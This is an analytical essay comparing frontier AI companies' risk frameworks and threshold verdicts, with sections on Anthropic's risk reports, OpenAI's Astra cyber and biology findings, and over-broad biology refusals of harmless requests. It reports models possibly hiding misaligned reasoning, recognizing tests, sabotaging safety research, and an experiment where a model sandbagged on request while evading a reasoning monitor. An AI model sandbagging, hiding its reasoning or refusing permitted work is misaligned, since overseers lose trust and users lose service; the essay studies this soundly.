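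METR had three significant objections. A model might learn not to write down its misaligned reasoning without planning the deception. It might also recognize tests without writing that down, which would make the alignment assessment less reliable than Anthropic thought. And Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR did not think any of these objections overturned the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

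The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, since a model that loses reward for revealing bad intentions may learn to conceal them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. METR counted six significant issues in an earlier version of its review and three in the final one.

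In its March 2026 review summary for Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again disputed the alignment assessment. It thought the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was other misbehavior too. It also found several supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments.

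METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the report's conclusion about risk more strongly than it supports the decision to release.

The October 2026 review of the August misalignment section was a smaller exercise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the internal version of the report. They could therefore test whether the argument was coherent, but were much less likely to find a factual error like the one about training pressure. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor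 changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering their conclusions.

In its 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR rejected parts of the reasoning but accepted the rating. In August, thezvi disagreed with Claims 6 and 7 but also supported the "low" rating. The conclusions may have had enough support to hold despite a few bad arguments, which was METR's view of the pilot. But "low" is also vague enough that people with quite different estimates can agree to it.

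### From required controls to required arguments

Anthropic's earlier policies listed the controls that a model would need at each safety level. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models. It says AI is developing so fast that the company can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Anthropic prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue, and which attackers or other actors the argument should cover.

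For known biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic mentions likely safeguards, such as restrictions that are hard to get around, but a developer could use others.

The argument can also expand as models become more dangerous. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can rely on the model's limited abilities. Later, the developer would probably need some combination of internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. Once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the evidence in the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence.

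Another reason for changing the old policy, according to GovAI, is that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic should find it easier to report honestly if it can acknowledge a high risk without automatically having to stop a model, but this also restricts the company less.

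Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide. For now, its own executives decide. It requires outside review only when a report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. GovAI notes that the company no longer commits to the affirmative case.

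### The case for narrative judgment

Evidence about dangerous abilities is usually mixed, as it was for M, and a narrative report can describe the conflict, which a bare verdict leaves out. But the people writing the report can also choose how much weight to give each finding. In the pilot, Anthropic cited the ease of jailbreaking Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, and complained more generally that readers could not tell which findings were critical to the conclusion. Companies could address much of this criticism by stating beforehand which results would change the rating.

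Tests also go out of date quickly, and a company can replace them in a narrative report without rewriting its policy. METR warned in the same review that Anthropic would soon need ways to set an upper bound on the capabilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. But the arguments go out of date as well, as the pilot's claim about complex tasks did. Everyone can see when a model passes a published trigger, but a company can replace a weakened argument with another and keep the same rating. Each report should therefore list the claims from the previous report that no longer hold.

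The third premise, that risk depends on safeguards as well as ability, is the most convincing. The same model is more dangerous if nobody monitors it and anyone can steal its weights, and a capability threshold cannot reflect this. But outsiders find it even harder to check a company's safeguards than its test scores. METR suggested testing Anthropic's monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had already identified. A single rating can also hide how much depends on the safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards and a dangerous model with excellent ones could both be rated "low", but only the second becomes a serious threat if its safeguards fail. Anthropic's formula separates ability from safeguards, so the company could publish a rating before safeguards next to the rating after them.

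Supporters also argue that experts notice things that tests miss. For example, METR's question about training pressure concerned how Anthropic had trained the model, and a capability test would not have answered it. But experts can miss things too. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model could acquire harmful long-term goals while in use and pass them to other copies through shared context. It calls this the most plausible route to consistently hostile behavior in current systems, though still quite unlikely.

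thezvi objected to Claim 7 on similar grounds. Anthropic had thought about its eight pathways in advance and prepared for them, so its success in dealing with them is weak evidence about threats that it did not foresee. The misalignment section also leaves out harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing some other goal, which thezvi thought described most of what had gone wrong at OpenAI that summer. Anthropic could check its list by recording, after every serious incident at any company, whether one of the eight pathways would have covered it.

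## What the leading companies publish, compared

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish capability thresholds and leave the final decision to their own staff. Their policies differ in what the thresholds describe, how much they rely on numerical cutoffs, and what the company has to do after a model crosses a threshold.

### The policies in force

OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI (2026), this remains the foundation of the company's approach, although it now also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. The newer document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, so readers need both for the full list of severe risks that OpenAI assesses. In their newsletter Frontier Risk, GovAI staff thought this separation unnecessary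 and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's apparent choice not to copy it.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, the fourth version in under two years. Anthropic uses the policy it rewrote in February 2026.

For other companies, the fullest comparisons date from December 2025. METR surveyed twelve published policies that month, including those of Meta, xAI and Microsoft but none from Chinese companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored policies from twelve companies. The entries below for Meta, xAI and Microsoft describe their policies as of December 2025.

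| Company | What the threshold describes | Public trigger score | Who decides | What follows a crossing | How the conclusion is graded or hedged | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilities, at "High" and "Critical" levels | Yes for biology, none for Critical cyber | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Safeguards before release (High) and during development (Critical) | "We believe", with no probability | Outsiders test the model, and OpenAI draws the conclusion |
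| Google DeepMind | Mostly help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Alert thresholds, without published values | "The appropriate governance function" | Risk assessment and safety case before external release | Acknowledges "subjective analysis" | Outside experts "as needed" |
| Anthropic | Abilities, with the argument a developer should then be able to make | No tests fixed in advance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An argued risk report, with full safeguards recommended to the whole industry | "Very low" or "low", with comparisons to earlier models | Required in narrow circumstances |
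| Meta | How far AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Levels of uplift, described in words | No executive risk officer documented | Development stops if a critical risk cannot be mitigated | Moderate, high or critical | General intention of oversight |
| xAI | Malicious use and loss of control | Yes, quantitative thresholds | No executive risk officer documented | Conditions for halting deployment, none for halting development | Numerical metrics | General intention of oversight |
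| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" to people of a stated skill | Qualitative, by choice | A related role, without detail | Conditions for halting deployment and development | Low, medium, high or critical | General intention of oversight |

xAI looks like the strictest company on public trigger scores. METR named only xAI and the coding company Magic as relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. But it found a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve policies, and neither xAI's nor Magic's was among them. xAI's policy also had no schedule for testing. A published score offers little protection if the company can reach it with a half-hearted test, or decide for itself when to run one.

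### One word, several dangers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use "critical" for different levels of capability. For biological weapons, Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" is closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical". Google DeepMind's level covers help that lets people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm. OpenAI rates a model High if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical threat. It rates a model Critical if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can be connected to equipment and make a regulated or new threat without human intervention.

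Microsoft rates a model High if it meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, and Critical if that threat is "highly dangerous". These thresholds differ from those of other companies, so two companies could agree about what a model can do and still publish different grades.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%. That is clear uplift by OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's standard. Meta might count it towards its moderate or high levels, which it defines by uplift. But the model hasn't uniquely enabled the attack, because the novice already had some chance of success without it.

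Google DeepMind considers rival models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, the company considers the added risk of its own release likely to be low. This is reasonable for one release, but if two companies reason this way, each can cite the other's model to justify its own release. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

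OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber is based on capability alone, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also includes risk. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. To reach Google DeepMind's, a model must provide enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", so testing the model alone cannot settle whether it has done so.

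A model reaches one of Google DeepMind's two thresholds for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially compared with historical rates. The company can confirm this only after the acceleration has begun, so any advance warning has to come from its alert thresholds, the earlier signals that a model may be getting close. Google DeepMind may use its own researchers' progress as evidence, as well as tests. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research than it does.

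Version 3.1 also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", meant to catch harm that is significant but not yet severe. Frontier Risk praised the idea but pointed out that Google DeepMind never explains where "significant" ends and "severe" begins. It also found the most important new level, for models stealthy and aware enough to undermine human control, notably vague because the company does not say which tests would show that a model had reached it.

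### The evidence behind OpenAI's cyber verdict

OpenAI's announcement about Astra is the clearest recent example of a company saying that a model has reached its top threshold. In August, OpenAI warned, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out this level. In the system card, published on 3 September, it wrote, "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold".

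Several automated tests support OpenAI's judgment of Astra's cyber capabilities. On 262 programs that models had to analyze without the source code, OpenAI reported that Astra fully solved 99.2% when given four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 targets modeled on OpenAI's internal systems, 21 of which involved previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. OpenAI did not set a score on any of its cyber tests that would trigger a Critical rating, so none of these results could have decided the rating.

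The strongest evidence came from the expert-led browser attack. Astra had the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and OpenAI's security experts could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

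Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular, a security company, ran Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI published these results without trying to reconcile them with its own. Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "hardened", or given Astra less time and fewer agents than OpenAI did.

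The threshold requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to use judgment to infer "many" from those two. The inference was reasonable, because a model that can succeed against two of the world's better-defended programs can probably succeed against others, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate. But OpenAI had not said in advance how many systems would count as "many", and another company could have reported from the same evidence that its model was close to the threshold but had not crossed it.

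Later evidence has favored OpenAI's reading. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testing used a simulated company network that had been through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve tests, while the original Astra completed eleven before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. Sol completed none. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' ability rather than the danger of the public product. They are most relevant to the other way to reach Critical, which is carrying out a whole attack from a high-level goal, though they come from a single network.

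### Where OpenAI does publish numbers

OpenAI's biology verdict on Astra looks more like a pass/fail result. OpenAI uses four tests for its High level and publishes an "indicative" score for each. Astra exceeded that score on three of the tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High.

Astra passed three of the four tests. It failed a set of 108 questions about errors in published laboratory procedures, scoring 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a trigger of 54%. OpenAI thinks two of the tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative and is considering dropping them, which would leave one pass and one fail. The system card has no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass, so OpenAI's specialists still have to decide how to interpret the combined results.

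Reporting the triggers to a decimal place overstates their precision. For one test, OpenAI set the trigger at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. With so few experts, that figure depends largely on how the third- and fourth-best happened to score.

At the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests of biological design, three of them new. In one, models had to predict how well three newly studied bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of various mammals. The trigger was 0.75, and Astra's best score was 0.45. OpenAI wrote that triggers for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it based its choices partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the trigger on all four tests and came closest on the older one, scoring 0.528 against a trigger of 0.600.

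OpenAI also concluded that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement. One piece of evidence was a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the trigger.

A "not reached" verdict is reliable only if the model was trying. In a separate experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably.

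The experiment shows what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra better behaved than Sol, so the experiment is not evidence that Astra held back on the bug test. It still affects how confident a reader should be in the self-improvement verdict. OpenAI reported the experiment in the chapter on monitoring and gave the verdict at the start of the next chapter without that qualification.

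OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) labels the different uses of tests more openly. Its headings describe the biology and self-improvement tests as "used to assess" a threshold, but the cyber tests as "used to inform the assessment" of one. It lists other tests under "additional informational assessments". These labels at least show readers which results OpenAI treats as central.

### From a finding to a safeguard

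After a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards in OpenAI's framework did not mention the level of assurance required, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI had to apply this wording to Astra. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. An internal safety group then made a recommendation based on a confidential report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The safeguards may well be sufficient, but no published standard sets a minimum refusal rate.

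The Critical verdict meant that OpenAI's framework required safeguards during Astra's development. From August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that crossed only the cyber threshold could stay in use inside the company without the monitoring that OpenAI introduced. When a model reaches a misuse threshold like this one, the company must show that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. The company argues that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders. The framework does require adequate protection against theft of the model's weights, and its new level for stealthy models covers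 risky internal use.

Google DeepMind also makes several decisions before it announces any crossing. It tests each new frontier model before first releasing it externally. For later versions, it runs a full assessment only if the model has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they decide it is still far away, the company can move the alert threshold.

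Each of these choices is defensible, since not every minor update needs a full assessment and a badly placed alarm should be moved. But the framework does not identify who makes them. Its one-paragraph governance section attributes responsibility to "all levels of the organization". Frontier Risk complained that it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

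Under its framework, Google DeepMind also commits to little disclosure when a model reaches a critical level. It "aims" to share relevant information with governments if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That aim does not cover cases where the company believes it has dealt with the risk.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, tried to measure how much these policies commit companies to. They scored each of the twelve on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions.

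Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not doing what at least one competitor already did.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combination was 75%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the other eight companies scored zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk officers and internal audits are familiar in other industries, and a company could adopt them without any advance in the science of testing models.

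Even the best companies did poorly on some criteria. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Stelling and colleagues also found that the policies often qualified the most important actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They concluded that the policies were better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

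The researchers acknowledge that the scores measure whether companies have made written commitments, not how good those commitments are or what companies do, and that the scoring involves subjective judgment. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by a team led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's researchers, so a low score partly means that a company disagrees with that proposal. Cohere ranked last, but METR found that the company's policy had no capability thresholds and dealt with matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so the study judged it partly against a purpose it was not written for.

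The criteria also favor advance commitments. The ideal policy would state an acceptable level of risk in terms of probability and severity, then pair each measurable warning sign with a measurable standard for safeguards. A company that relies on expert judgment would lose points for not setting these in advance, even if its later arguments were good.

Two of the leading policies have changed since the study. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it replaced two months later with one that loosened its commitment to pause and required regular risk reports. On the study's criteria, the new policy would probably lose points for the looser commitment and might gain some for transparency because of the reports. Google DeepMind now sets out its risk process in five explicit steps, but its one-paragraph governance section does little to close the widest gap in the study. OpenAI's framework has not changed.

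### Verdicts reached by judgment

Most of these documents combine pass/fail thresholds with expert judgment. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young, but it still assigns each model one of four grades. Google DeepMind uses its framework to decide whether a model has reached a given level, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI announces threshold crossings in pass/fail terms, but experts weighed the cyber evidence without a score that would trigger a crossing, and they decided what three passes out of four meant in biology. Anthropic argues at length about the level of risk and also states whether models have crossed thresholds.

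The law now pushes companies to keep some form of threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice, which they can do to show that they comply with its AI Act, commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California can also fine companies up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to word their thresholds loosely, though Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

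Companies could make their verdicts easier to check by setting criteria before testing, even if the verdicts still depend partly on expert judgment. Before testing Astra, OpenAI could have said how many hardened systems a model must break into, how much help it may have, and what would happen if an outside tester got a different result. Its experts would still have had to judge whether a target was hardened, but outsiders could have checked the rest of the verdict against those criteria.

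## When a dangerous capability can be neither shown nor ruled out

Testers can't use a yes-or-no verdict to report that they are unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose M's testers want to know whether it gives a malicious novice at least a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the figure in Karnofsky's example. M beats most virologists on the question set, so the testers can't rule out a chance that high. But few novices finished the laboratory work, so they can't show it either. Their estimate might range from 3% to 20%.

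### Why this outcome became common

Rule-out tests are conclusive only as long as models fail them. Once a model passes, testers need a test closer to the real task. For biological weapons, the nearest substitute is a laboratory trial with novices, which can be inconclusive, as the one by Hong and colleagues was.

Cyber abilities are easier to confirm than biological ones, because testers can let a model attack a copy of a real browser and see whether it gets in. OpenAI took less than a month to resolve its doubts about whether Astra was Critical. Anthropic has not resolved similar doubts in biology. It said in May 2025 that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon. In September 2026, it still found it hard to say whether a much stronger model had crossed a very similar threshold.

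By November 2025, the problem had spread to a higher threshold, which partly concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons program to the standard of a first-tier one. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's determination that the model "does not cross" this threshold. Anthropic's next word was "However", because it was finding the threshold hard to rule out. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the safeguards that Anthropic chose for its next model, but thought the process behind such decisions "is breaking down". (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

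### Who has the burden of proof

With evidence like M's, the verdict depends on who has to prove what. A company can treat a threshold as crossed only if testers have shown that the model has the ability, or it can treat the threshold as crossed unless testers have ruled the ability out. Here are both rules applied to three estimates of a novice's chance of success, with the threshold at 10%:

| Testers' estimate | Crossed only if shown | Crossed unless ruled out |
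|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 3% to 20% | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 15% to 40% | Crossed | Crossed |

The rules give different verdicts only when the estimate's range includes the threshold, as M's does. Two companies with the same evidence about M could both report it honestly and still publish opposite verdicts.

The rule also affects how much a company gains from testing well. A company can get a verdict of "not crossed" by running weak tests if somebody has to show the danger, but if the company has to rule the danger out, weak tests leave it with safeguards it may not need.

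Anthropic's earlier policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy also let the company apply stronger safeguards even when it wasn't sure a model needed them.

### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some related tests, so Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them, and it expected to have to fix their first version.

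In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten sets of tests related to such weapons, including an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons and a test of whether the model could evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision in words rather than scores. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some weapons-related tasks, such as acquiring a virus, and behaved more worryingly in expert red-teaming. Some outside red-teamers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested.

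Anthropic found that it "could not rule out the need" for the stronger safeguards. It was still investigating whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if it found that the model did not. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, had improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get around a model's protections and could extract a long series of instructions. They were not meant to block single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and exempted some vetted users from the blocks. To protect the model's weights,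 it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

OpenAI faced a similar question in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and do research in several steps. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it did not "have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but had decided to treat the launch as High in biology anyway and had activated the safeguards for that level.

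OpenAI described this as a precautionary choice, while Anthropic's policy had required it to act on its doubts. OpenAI's wording is also harder to interpret, because a company that lacks definitive evidence might think a capability is 20% likely or 80% likely, and readers could not tell which was closer to OpenAI's view.

Google's decision came two weeks later, with its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the company carried out a full safety review because Deep Think had "exceptional differences" from earlier models. Google found that the model may have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

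This finding is uncertain in two ways. Deep Think may have reached the alert threshold, and under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert means only that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Yet The Decoder reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold" in some areas and could significantly help such people. An alert also committed Google to less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's decision did, because it led to a wider assessment instead of a fixed set of safeguards. Google has continued to report alerts, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

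The labels in these announcements may reflect the companies' different rules more than any difference between the models. A reader who compared them could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that ChatGPT agent was the most dangerous of the three, because OpenAI rated it "High", and that Deep Think was the least dangerous.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches "CB-2", which covers novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The CB-2 wording dates from May 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers it harder to meet than the old wording.

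Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, but it states the CB-1 finding with three different degrees of confidence. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. After giving the test results, it concludes that Mythos 5.1's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. A board member who read only the summary would think the finding was established, although Anthropic describes it elsewhere as a possibility.

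The test results fit the most cautious wording best. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the trigger score of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on SecureBio's virology questions. Anthropic's trigger for that test is the experts' average, which is lower than OpenAI's threshold for the same test. In the DNA-screening test, Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, when even "low concern" required meeting them for all ten. But Anthropic doubts that this test shows whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop it.

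For CB-2, Anthropic relied on weaknesses it found in Mythos 5.1, which was poor at coming up with new ideas, at strategic judgment and at knowing how far to trust its own technical claims. The model also made mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that were guesses. Anthropic's case relied mostly on red-teaming, and the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May.

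Expert red-teamers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4, which is the clearest evidence for Anthropic's verdict.

Another exercise partly contradicts the verdict. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had "largely" overcome their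 lack of expertise.

This result is evidence that people can work around at least some of the weaknesses Anthropic listed, although the task was defensive, there were only five teams, and a specialist with a PhD is not necessarily one of the world's leading experts. Red-teamers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, and the well-resourced team in Anthropic's definition of CB-2 would probably include such people. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be worse in the version it red-teamed, from which it had removed the safety training. If so, the tests understate what the normal model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

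Anthropic reached the same verdict three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2. This made the verdict easier to follow, because readers could see which earlier findings it depended on.

Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from another set of 16-hour exercises. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 did. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still found "subtle yet pervasive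 failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimating how new the model's ideas were.

If the exercises were comparable, the estimated time saved nearly doubled in about seven weeks, but the verdict stayed the same. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have put it above that threshold. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance. Anthropic could answer his question about the number by stating, for instance, that it would treat CB-2 as crossed if reports regularly scored 7 out of 10 for feasibility.

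Anthropic's statements of uncertainty are hard to compare as well. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. In September, it held the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", although it thought the newer model was modestly more capable. Anthropic may have become more confident because biologists who had tried both models rated the newer one as equal or worse, or it may have just chosen different words. A rough probability for each model would have shown whether its confidence had changed.

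Uncertainty did affect the safeguards. Anthropic gave all these models a CB-2 verdict of "not crossed", but it still restricted access to their more advanced biology abilities. For Mythos 5.1, it cited the model's advanced capabilities as the reason.

### When no new model can be ruled out

The rule "treat as crossed unless ruled out" works well for an occasional doubtful model but is harder to accept when every new model is doubtful. In 2025, Anthropic could still say that Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold for known weapons. Now it treats even Sonnet 5.5, from the same line of models, as having CB-1 capabilities. Under this rule, a future model could go without the safeguards only if somebody invented a better test or the model were weaker than its predecessors.

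Legitimate researchers bear much of the burden. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in June 2026, it diverted questions on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that this would sometimes catch harmless requests, but put the average at under 5% of sessions. That average probably understates the effect on biologists, since most people never ask about biology. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that the range of questions affected was "sometimes comically" broad.

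In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still restricted work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. Such a large cut after two months suggests that most of the original blocks had done little for safety, unless Anthropic had decided to accept more risk.

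SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 expert-written prompts to track which biology questions models answer. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Some of the harmless prompts are close to dangerous work, but the model still left more than four in ten of all the harmless prompts unanswered.

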